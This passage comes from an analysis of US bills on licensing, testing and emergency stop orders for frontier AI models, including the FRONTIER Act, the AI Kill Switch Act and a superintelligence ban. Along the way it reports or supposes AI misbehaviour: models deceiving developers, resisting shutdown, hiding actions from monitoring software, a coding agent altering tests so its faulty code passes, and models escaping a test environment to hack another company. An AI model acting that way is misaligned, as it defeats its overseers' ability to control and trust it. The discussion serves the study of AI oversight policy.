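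Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, accepted licences for AI services in high-risk sectors but did not endorse licensing frontier models as such. He told the senators that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction" because people would always decide how much power to give a program. He also argued that a national rule could not contain the technology, since developers had published the main methods and no country controlled a chokepoint.

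Hartzog, a law professor, argued that the proposals did not go far enough. He said audits, assessments and certifications were necessary, but companies could reduce them to "box-checking exercises". He wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all, and to ban practices such as predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. His objection applies to the September framework, because its conditions for a licence were mostly procedures, and a company can follow every procedure and still build something harmful.

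Kennedy thought the effort was premature. He said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose". He thought it would more likely take small steps, such as his own bill to make companies tell consumers when they were seeing AI-generated content. No licensing statute passed that year. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 required testing instead of a licence.

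### From a licence to a power to prohibit

In April 2024 another group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a narrower framework that covered only grave biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in those fields. Developers would have to notify the government before training and obtain a licence before deployment. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might be cleared for open release while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers. The senators had not decided who should issue the licences, but suggested the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a coordinating body or a new agency.

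The bill that followed, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), kept the threshold but dropped the licence. Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024 with his three earlier partners and Senator Maggie Hassan. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, headed by a new Under Secretary whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent.

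Under the proposed procedure, the office designs an evaluation, and the developer runs it on its own model. The developer sends the results to the Under Secretary with written notice that it intends to deploy the model. The Under Secretary "may initiate a review", and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. If the review finds that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit its deployment, but must tell the developer within five days of completing the review. The developer can then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

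The evaluation compares a model with a "baseline risk", which is what a person could do without any covered model. This standard is sensible for weapons because much dangerous information is already in libraries and on the internet, so what matters is how much the model adds. But the bill bars the Under Secretary from requiring tests for risks other than weapons and cyber. A model that passed could still deceive its developer or resist being shut down, and the office could not use the evaluation to find out.

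The bill's enforcement section forbids anyone to deploy a model "that has been prohibited from deployment", so a developer that has met its other duties may release any model that no official has prohibited, even if the Under Secretary never reviewed it. While a review is under way, the bill does not expressly require the developer to wait for the result. It directs the Under Secretary to write rules for the review process, and those rules could add a waiting period. Without one, a developer could give notice on Monday and publish the model's parameters on Friday, and a prohibition three months later would come too late to recall them. The label "licensing bill", used in some press summaries, fits the April framework better than the December text.

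Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison. Failure to comply with other duties could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

Two definitions narrow the bill's scope. "Deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody, as in the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so the bill does not require review of internal use. A covered model must also be "accessible to users in the United States", but a model in training usually has no users. A company might therefore argue that the bill's safety-testing and cybersecurity standards for training did not yet apply, even though the bill defines a developer to include anyone taking steps to start a training run. A court would probably try to give the training provisions some effect, but a drafter could avoid the dispute by covering models that the developer intends to make accessible.

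The bill would also have given officials a way to find large training projects. Owners of data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would have had to report the centres' locations. Such a centre would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in about 11.6 days at full capacity, or a little over 23 days at half capacity. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check the identity of foreign customers.

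Congress would have kept more control over the definition of a covered model than over any decision to release one. The Secretary of Commerce could have recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, but changing the threshold would have required a new statute. Congress would also have received the standard rubrics for judging test results and an annual report on the number and outcomes of reviews. Members would have had no special procedure for overturning a decision to allow or block a release.

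The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and died 15 days after its introduction, when that Congress ended. Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

### A model bill with permits

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had published a much stricter model bill in April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they were likely to be, with training compute as an initial guide. Developers of "high concern" systems would have needed permits, including one before training and another before deployment. Most AI developers would have fallen below that tier, and the bill included a quick way to exempt plainly harmless systems from the heavier rules.

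Under S. 5616, a release could go ahead unless officials stopped it, whereas the model bill made it unlawful for a developer to begin without a permit. The model bill also covered an earlier stage, with rules for tracking the specialised chips used in large-scale training, and it let the government halt dangerous AI work in an emergency. Combining permits with emergency powers makes sense if, as Amodei had warned, tests before release will miss some dangers.

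The agency, not Congress, would have decided on each permit. Its officials would also have had considerable freedom to adjust the technical definitions as AI changed. That freedom would have addressed Welch's complaint about the speed of Congress, but S. 5616 would have given elected members more control over the threshold. No member of Congress introduced the model bill.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

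The most common objection to these proposals is that they would benefit the leading companies. An established company can pay for lawyers and safety staff, and withstand months of delay, more easily than a new one. Although Marcus supported an agency, he warned at the first hearing that regulation might resemble "greenwashing", with little effect on safety but enough paperwork to "keep out the little players". Booker was already worried about how few companies controlled the technology. Hawley said in July that his nightmare was AI in the hands of two or three corporations that were "basically governments unto themselves".

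Altman replied that the rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and leave small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects mostly alone. A compute threshold does this fairly well at first. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest model it released openly in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well below the threshold in S. 5616. In 2023, Bengio put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million. A company that can raise that much can probably pay for an evaluation too, and the cost of chips is a bigger barrier for it than the cost of a licence application.

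The reply is weaker for a company trying to become the fourth or fifth at the frontier. It would have to cross the threshold to compete, and it could lose customers and investors during a delay of several months, just when it had spent the most. The threshold also covers more developers every year if training runs keep growing and nobody raises it. S. 5616 stated that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but only in its opening statement of Congress's views, which gives an applicant no right to a faster decision. The bill's fixed deadline and right of appeal help a small company more.

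A threshold also doesn't address Hawley's point about regulatory capture. An agency that regulates only four or five companies will depend on them for technical knowledge and probably for some of its future staff. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed conflict-of-interest rules and Altman proposed independent audits, but the agency would still have to pay for expertise from its own budget. S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. That is a small staff to check the work of companies that could spend more than the office's entire budget on a single training run.

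Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing general-purpose models would concentrate power in the organisations allowed to have them, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. Openly published models let universities, small companies and critics of the large developers study AI without permission. Dally argued similarly in September that wide availability would encourage innovation and keep AI from becoming "concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms".

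Bengio, himself an academic, thought governments should prevent further open releases of the largest models. He reasoned that training such a model is very expensive, but once its parameters are public, someone with little money can retrain it for a harmful task and remove its safeguards. A licensing agency cannot reverse the release. The tiered licences in the April 2024 framework were an attempted compromise that would have allowed open release of models that comfortably passed the weapons tests. S. 5616 counted open release as deployment but gave the Under Secretary no express power to approve a model for restricted access only. The Under Secretary could prohibit deployment or allow it, although the threat of prohibition might have persuaded a developer to accept limits.

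The disagreement is over whether a particular open model adds much to what dangerous people can already do. A licence mainly protects incumbents if the model adds little, but the loss of competition seems minor if the model makes a biological attack feasible for many more people. The baseline test in S. 5616 at least requires evidence on this question, which a ban on all open models above a threshold would not.

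### How the companies changed their positions

OpenAI moved furthest from its 2023 position. In March 2025 it sent the White House proposals for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, with relief from state AI laws. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe in requiring prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

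Cruz's comparison was loose, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to give notice, not get permission. But the question was about approval in advance, which Altman had recommended to Blumenthal's subcommittee almost exactly two years earlier, when he proposed tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed". When Welch asked him at that 2023 hearing about the dangers of an agency, Altman said that it might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He treated this then as a risk to manage in designing the licence, but by 2025 it had become one of his reasons not to have one.

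The licence Altman described in 2023 was for future systems more powerful than GPT-4. By May 2025, when he rejected the idea, OpenAI was already selling such systems, and a licensing requirement would have applied to its next release.

Anthropic's position changed less. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the *New York Times* for a national transparency standard that would require leading developers to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them. This would demand less of developers than having to pass a test, and it would not give officials the power to refuse approval. However, he was arguing against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and he presented transparency as something Congress could agree on while the science of testing improved.

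By 2026 Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, were all calling for more government oversight. Oversight can range from requiring companies to file reports to letting the government refuse a release, so people who call for it are not necessarily calling for the licence that Altman asked for in 2023. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, for instance, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

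## US bills that require testing or allow a stop order

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, relies on compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Three texts from 2026 rely more on a power to halt a model after work on it has begun: Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Press accounts have described S. 2938 as requiring government approval, and one of its clauses at first appears to require it.

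### What a developer must do under S. 2938

The bill applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its capability or the developer's size. It covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce, and anyone who takes steps to start a training run also counts as a developer. A small firm that substantially modified a published model above the threshold and sold the result would have the same duties as the company that trained it.

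Every covered developer must "participate in the program" and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the materials the programme needs, which can include the code, the training data and the model's parameters. A developer that refuses to take part faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, even if it never releases anything.

The bill forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires only taking part and handing over information. This resembles an approval requirement but is not one, because a developer does not have to pass any test or follow the Department's advice on containing the risks it finds.

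The bill does not define "participate", which could give the Department more power than the sponsors describe. Suppose a developer submits a model in March and wants to release it in April, but the testers are busy until June. If participating means enrolling and answering requests, the developer can release the model. If it means completing the tests, a slow department could keep the model off the market without giving a reason. The developer probably has the better argument, because the bill requires the programme to "offer" testing and never requires a developer to wait for a result. But with daily fines at stake, the developer's lawyers might advise it to wait. The bill has a similar gap at the start, because the Secretary has 90 days to set up the programme but the ban on deployment has no delayed start date.

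### What returns to Congress

Under S. 2938, Congress would decide which models the law covers. The Secretary can propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The bill sets no timetable for that resolution and does not protect it from a filibuster, so the 10²⁶ threshold would be hard to raise or lower. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation, those models would not have to be tested until both houses and the President agreed to cover them.

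The Secretary must also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, the first version would draw on about nine months of testing. The plan must recommend standards, "certification procedures, licensing requirements" and a structure for regulation, possibly a new agency, and propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing. The senators endorsed licensing in 2023, and the bill would now have the Energy Department study it.

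Some of this work would be difficult to base on tests. Under the bill, the programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which it defines to include deception by a model and threats to infrastructure, but also a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Testers can try to make a model deceive them, but they can't measure its effect on wages that way.

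The bill tells the Department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. It does not give anyone the power to nationalise a company, and Congress would have to pass another law to use that option.

The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. If Congress had not acted on the reports by then, the country would have neither compulsory testing nor a licensing system. The sunset clause ends only the programme and leaves the ban on deployment in the text. A careful drafter would end both together, though a court would probably not punish a developer for failing to join a programme that no longer existed.

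### The FRONTIER Act licenses the assessors

The FRONTIER Act began as a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the Republican Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

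The Act would license private assessors, called independent verification organisations, not models or developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate confirmation vote, which Romney's 2024 bill would have required.

A very large developer must hire a licensed assessor to report at least every six months on whether the company is keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The reports cover internal use as well as public release. If the assessor recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this response is enough, and the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary.

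A developer that skips one of these steps can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Act does not stop a developer from releasing a model after an unfavourable opinion, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. A future official could use those rules to give the assessors' findings more force.

An assessor can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a good reason to put its doubts in writing. The threat of a lawsuit adds little further incentive, because the Act protects assessors from liability for catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

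The assessment duty also depends on government licensing. It begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor with room for a client, so it would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed none.

### How a FRONTIER stop order would work

The Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders without a referral from an assessor, although an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. "Imminent" means "present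 or impending", so the Secretary can act before any harm occurs.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Normally the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close to wait. An order can stop all work on a model or only some of it, such as access for certain customers. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

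If the company receives a provisional order on 1 March, it has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide, and must issue a final order by 15 April, when the provisional order lapses. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary can renew the 90-day final order any number of times.

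The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. If the Secretary missed a deadline and the order lapsed on 15 April, the Secretary might be unable to stop the model again on the same evidence.

Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. They can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but under that standard judges usually accept an agency's reasoned judgement on technical questions. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

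Congress does not get a vote on the orders, but the Secretary must send each one to four congressional committees within three days and report to them twice a year on the use of the power.

The Act would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would bar states from making certification or other outside approval for catastrophic risk a condition of releasing a model. A legislator who favours approval requirements and votes for the Act would therefore give up the chance of getting one from a state in return for a federal stop order.

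### The AI Kill Switch Act waits for an incident

Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill measures a system by the cost of its computing power instead of the number of computing operations. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices, if the company offers them to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar and earns at least $500 million a year from them.

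Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described an authority to shut down or slow models "that the government deems too dangerous". The bill's text is narrower. It requires the Secretary to first determine that "a covered incident has occurred" outside structured testing, so a finding that a model is dangerous is not enough.

Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. A system can also cause a covered incident without hurting anyone, by interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from monitoring software, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that altered a test to make its own faulty program pass might meet the last description. The Secretary could therefore often find that an incident had occurred, but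 any order would have to be proportionate to it.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) reported that regulators could respond in stages, from slowing a model to shutting it down. Under the bill, however, the power to give orders begins with an incident. The bill mentions graduated measures for a "credible risk" of an incident only as something for the Secretary to consider when writing rules on what companies must be technically able to do.

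Once the Secretary has acted, the bill favours the government more than the FRONTIER Act does. An order has no expiry date. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force, and if the Secretary has not answered within five days, the request fails and the model stays shut down. Under the FRONTIER Act, the restriction on a model eventually ends if officials do not respond. The company can also appeal to a federal court. Disobeying an order can cost up to $20 million a day.

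The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could widen or narrow them without a vote in Congress, whereas S. 2938 requires a joint resolution for any change. Under this bill, Congress would receive a report after each shutdown order, but with no set deadline.

### How the sponsors used the July incident

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ted Lieu's office cited this in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) as evidence that the danger was "no longer theoretical". It also cited Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down because of their hacking abilities, and said the bill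 "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

The incident helped the sponsors make their case, but it did not prompt the drafting. The printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. It is also unclear whether the bill would have applied. OpenAI could argue that the models were undergoing structured testing, which the bill's definition of an incident excludes. The government could reply that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment. Even if that reply succeeded, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, so it would probably not cover an unreleased model.

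The fit with the Anthropic case is worse, because the government was worried about what Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could do, and a dangerous ability is not a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act would suit that case better because it lets the Secretary act on an impending risk.

The hacks continued after July. In an August television interview, reported in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cited unauthorised intrusions by AI agents as a reason for Congress to act before the end of the year. If the bill is meant to address such intrusions, its sponsors could improve it by covering unreleased models and stating that an escape from a test counts as an incident.

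### Anthropic's draft sends the question to a court

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked lawmakers to give governments "the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". The company's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, gave the government a much weaker power than many readers of those statements had expected.

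The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any finding by an outside evaluator, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

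Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft would require an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries before a model could be stopped. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so the criticism that they are too high applies to both texts. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model first and have a court review later whether the decision was reasonable, while Anthropic's draft would keep the model available until a judge independently agreed that it was dangerous.

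Both texts rely on outside evaluators whom the developers pay. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or federal standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim notes that the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Congress would therefore have to pass a new statute to correct the problem.

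*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and wanted a safeguard against its abuse. That fear has some basis, since the government had already shut down two of Anthropic's models under a law written for exports. Cimino compared the procedure to emergency court orders in workplace safety, and accepted that the bar should not be so high that officials never use the power. He also promised to revise the draft's limits on state law.

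Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI policy, replied that workplace accidents are "ordinary amounts of danger", while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even the workplace statute lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wanted the government to stop the model first and argue about it afterwards, under a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge. The FRONTIER Act provides something close to this.

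Hashim does say the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as by including stronger provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

### Three cases under the four texts

The bills diverge most clearly when applied to the same facts:

| Case | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that an unreleased model could help make a biological weapon | The Energy Department reports the risk but cannot stop the release | The Secretary of Commerce can stop the release if the risk is imminent | No order, because no incident has occurred | A court can block the release if Commerce proves an imminent risk |
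| A model on sale hides its actions from monitoring software, and nobody is hurt | No power to stop it | An order only if the behaviour creates an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a proportionate response | A court order only if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test and hacks another company | No power to stop it | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend internal use if an imminent catastrophic risk remains | Doubtful | A court order only if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk |

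### Approval in advance or intervention later

Supporters of testing and stop orders argue that approval in advance would slow every release to catch a few bad ones. The 2024 Romney bill allowed 90 days for a review, and a queue could make the wait longer. Under a stop-order law, most models go on sale immediately, and a small agency can concentrate on those that worry it. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions would hurt American competitiveness. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, said "brakes are the reason cars go fast," claiming that control can even help companies grow.

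A stop order also doesn't require a company to prove that its model is safe, which may be impossible with current tests. The company can contest a specific accusation more easily than an official's general unease. Under a licensing law, an official who disliked a company for political reasons could simply delay its application.

S. 2938 reflects a different argument, that Congress should collect evidence before choosing a permanent system. Its stated purpose includes ensuring that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". The argument is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a licensing agency would have no sound standards to apply, but a less persuasive reason to let every model through in the meantime.

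The main objection to a stop order is that the harm may have begun before officials issue it, and no order can recall published or stolen parameters. Officials may also learn of the problem too late, because a cyberattack could be over well before companies have to report it. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, whereas the FRONTIER Act generally allows 72 hours.

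A stop order also becomes harder to use as more people depend on a model. Stopping a model before release disappoints its developer and some waiting customers, but the same order a year after release might interrupt work in hospitals and banks. Anthropic's draft would have the court weigh that disruption, and an elected official would weigh it even if not required to. Evidence that would justify blocking a model before release might therefore not be enough to get it withdrawn later, even if the danger had not changed.

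Anthropic used to be more sceptical of early intervention. In 2024 it urged California lawmakers to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", as quoted in the discussion of *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*. By November 2026, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A requirement to hold a model back can prevent the first harm only if it applies before release.

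The July incident is better evidence for rules on how companies contain a model while they train and test it than for release approval or stop orders. A permit or some other law could impose such rules. Politico reported that the incident led lawmakers to press for compulsory testing before deployment, but the OpenAI models escaped during testing, before an approval requirement at public release would have applied. A stop order could have prevented the hack only if someone had foreseen it.

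A drafter could make a testing bill more effective without creating a full licensing system. For example, S. 2938 could forbid deployment until 30 days after the Energy Department's report, and let the Secretary of Commerce extend the ban if the department found a serious danger. Most developers would face only a short wait. A developer whose model did badly would need the government's permission to release it, and Congress would have to decide whether to give the Secretary the power to grant that permission or keep the power for itself.

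## US bills that ban superintelligence and license other advanced AI

Unlike the testing and stop-order bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require federal permission to build advanced AI. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need the department's permission to build and release those models. Congress itself would set the ban but leave most decisions about the pause and permissions to the department. In late September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a second bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would leave even more decisions to an agency.

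Sanders and Casar announced "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September and released a short summary. They unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, with a longer section-by-section summary. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Sanders had introduced the bill on 3 September, but Forkast noted that it then had no number, committee or list of cosponsors. The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates, so an article from early September may describe a different ban.

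### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

As described in the early summary, the Sanders bill would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill text covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability.

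The new wording makes a large difference for current models. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the first announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, whereas superintelligence surpasses it. If Brockman was right, Astra probably met the early definition at release, so no official could have licensed it and the new agency would have had to supervise its destruction. Under the later wording, OpenAI could argue that Astra equals human reasoning but does not surpass it.

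How long that answer would work depends on which people the law compares AI with. Suppose a model does better than a typical adult at 80 out of 100 kinds of mental work, better than an experienced professional at 45, and better than the best living specialist at 10. It exceeds human performance in most domains only if the comparison is with the typical adult. A technology executive interviewed for *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) defined superintelligence as surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field", a standard that the model in this example would fall far short of.

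The phrase "domains or tasks" is also hard to apply. A model might outperform doctors at most tasks in medicine, such as reading scans and recalling drug interactions, and still be unable to run a clinic. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could therefore reach different results depending on whether they counted tasks or domains.

The early summary also covered a system that someone could easily modify to reach the threshold. That wording would apply to a developer that trained a model to underperform or withheld a tool the model needed to perform at its best. But a lawful model could also become unlawful because outsiders found a better way to use it. Later versions of the bill may not include this wording.

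A second test applies to any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it is worse than people at most things. The early summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment, a phrase that a court could read broadly. Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer it from smaller experiments that check, for example, whether the model can copy itself to other computers or design a pathogen.

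Neither test depends on training compute. A developer that found a cheap way to build superintelligence would still break the law.

In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. The bill's first test instead concerns performance alone, so it would ban a system that outperformed people even if it always obeyed shutdown commands. That test would not ban a less capable system that resisted shutdown, so whether the bill bans such a system depends on another part of the text.

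### Precursor characteristics

The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities its sponsors regard as steps towards superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Accounts differ on what happens if a model has one of these abilities. Roll Call reports that the bill bans such systems, while Stan describes a model's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. The sponsors' early documents support both readings. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders included systems "that have dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. The summary released with it said the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which suggests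 that a developer could keep the model once it had fixed the problem.

A ban on every system with a precursor would be far wider than a ban on superintelligence. Current chatbots can deceive people, and so can a poker program that bluffs. Taken literally, such a ban would cover much of the AI now on sale, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance to reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. If the precursors are only warning signs, the department would decide how to respond, and a model that could help build a weapon might stay in use while officials deliberated. A middle reading, under which a developer must remove the ability before going further, fits the early summary best. Which reading is correct depends on the verb used with the list of precursors in the bill's text. A drafter who wanted the middle reading should also specify how strong an ability must be to count.

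### A pause that the department can end

The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and Romney's 2024 bill. It would cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example and Meta's Llama 3.1. With the 16,000 chips in that example, a developer would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days and 10²⁶ in almost five months. By late 2026 the pause would therefore affect companies well behind the leaders.

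Stan reports that the pause would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. MeriTalk's article correctly says that the department would make the rules, but its first sentence mistakenly says the pause would last "until Congress establishes federal safety rules". Under the bill, the department could end the pause without further action by Congress. Sanders's separate data-centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is closer to what MeriTalk described because its moratorium would stay in force until Congress passed another law.

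Congress would still have some influence over how long the pause lasts. It would have to fund the department, and the Senate would vote on the President's choice of Secretary. Congress could also overturn the department's rules under the Congressional Review Act if the President agreed, but the pause would then probably continue because no rules would be in place. It could end the pause early by passing a statute.

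The President's influence would be greater. A President who disliked the law could fill the posts quickly and have the department issue short, permissive rules, since a clear rule can still allow almost anything. One who wanted the pause to last could leave the post of Secretary vacant. Federal agencies often take more than a year to write a major rule even when everyone involved wants it finished.

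Full staffing is an awkward legal condition because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. A developer might sue to establish that the pause was over, and a campaign group might sue to keep it in place. A judge would then have to decide how many vacancies the law allows. The bill could avoid this by ending the pause when the Secretary issues a formal certificate or when specified rules take effect.

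The pause applies to development, so companies could probably keep selling the models they already had. Its effect would depend heavily on what counts as development. Developers regularly retrain finished models to fix security flaws, and a pause that forbade this would leave known flaws in products that millions of people use, but one that allowed all retraining would let a company turn an existing model into a much better one.

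### Charters, plans and final approval

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, the bill's name for a licence. According to Roll Call, the department's rules would also have to require companies to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. This final approval would cover the model rather than the company, a second check that the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not clearly include.

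The plan may be a weaker check than the other two, because a company must submit it but nobody has to approve it. If officials thought a training run was too dangerous, they might have to threaten the company's charter to stop it, unless the department's rules forbade training until they had accepted the plan. Final approval comes before public deployment, so a chartered company might also finish a model and use it internally for months before applying. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and would probably know about this use, but it might not have the power to stop it.

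A board of AI experts would advise the department independently but make no decisions. A company planning an expensive training run would want to know the standard for approval and what happens if officials miss a deadline, but both could be left to the department's rules. If those rules set no deadline, the department could keep a model off the market by not making a decision.

| Decision | Who makes it |
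|---|---|
| Whether to ban superintelligence | Congress, by passing the bill |
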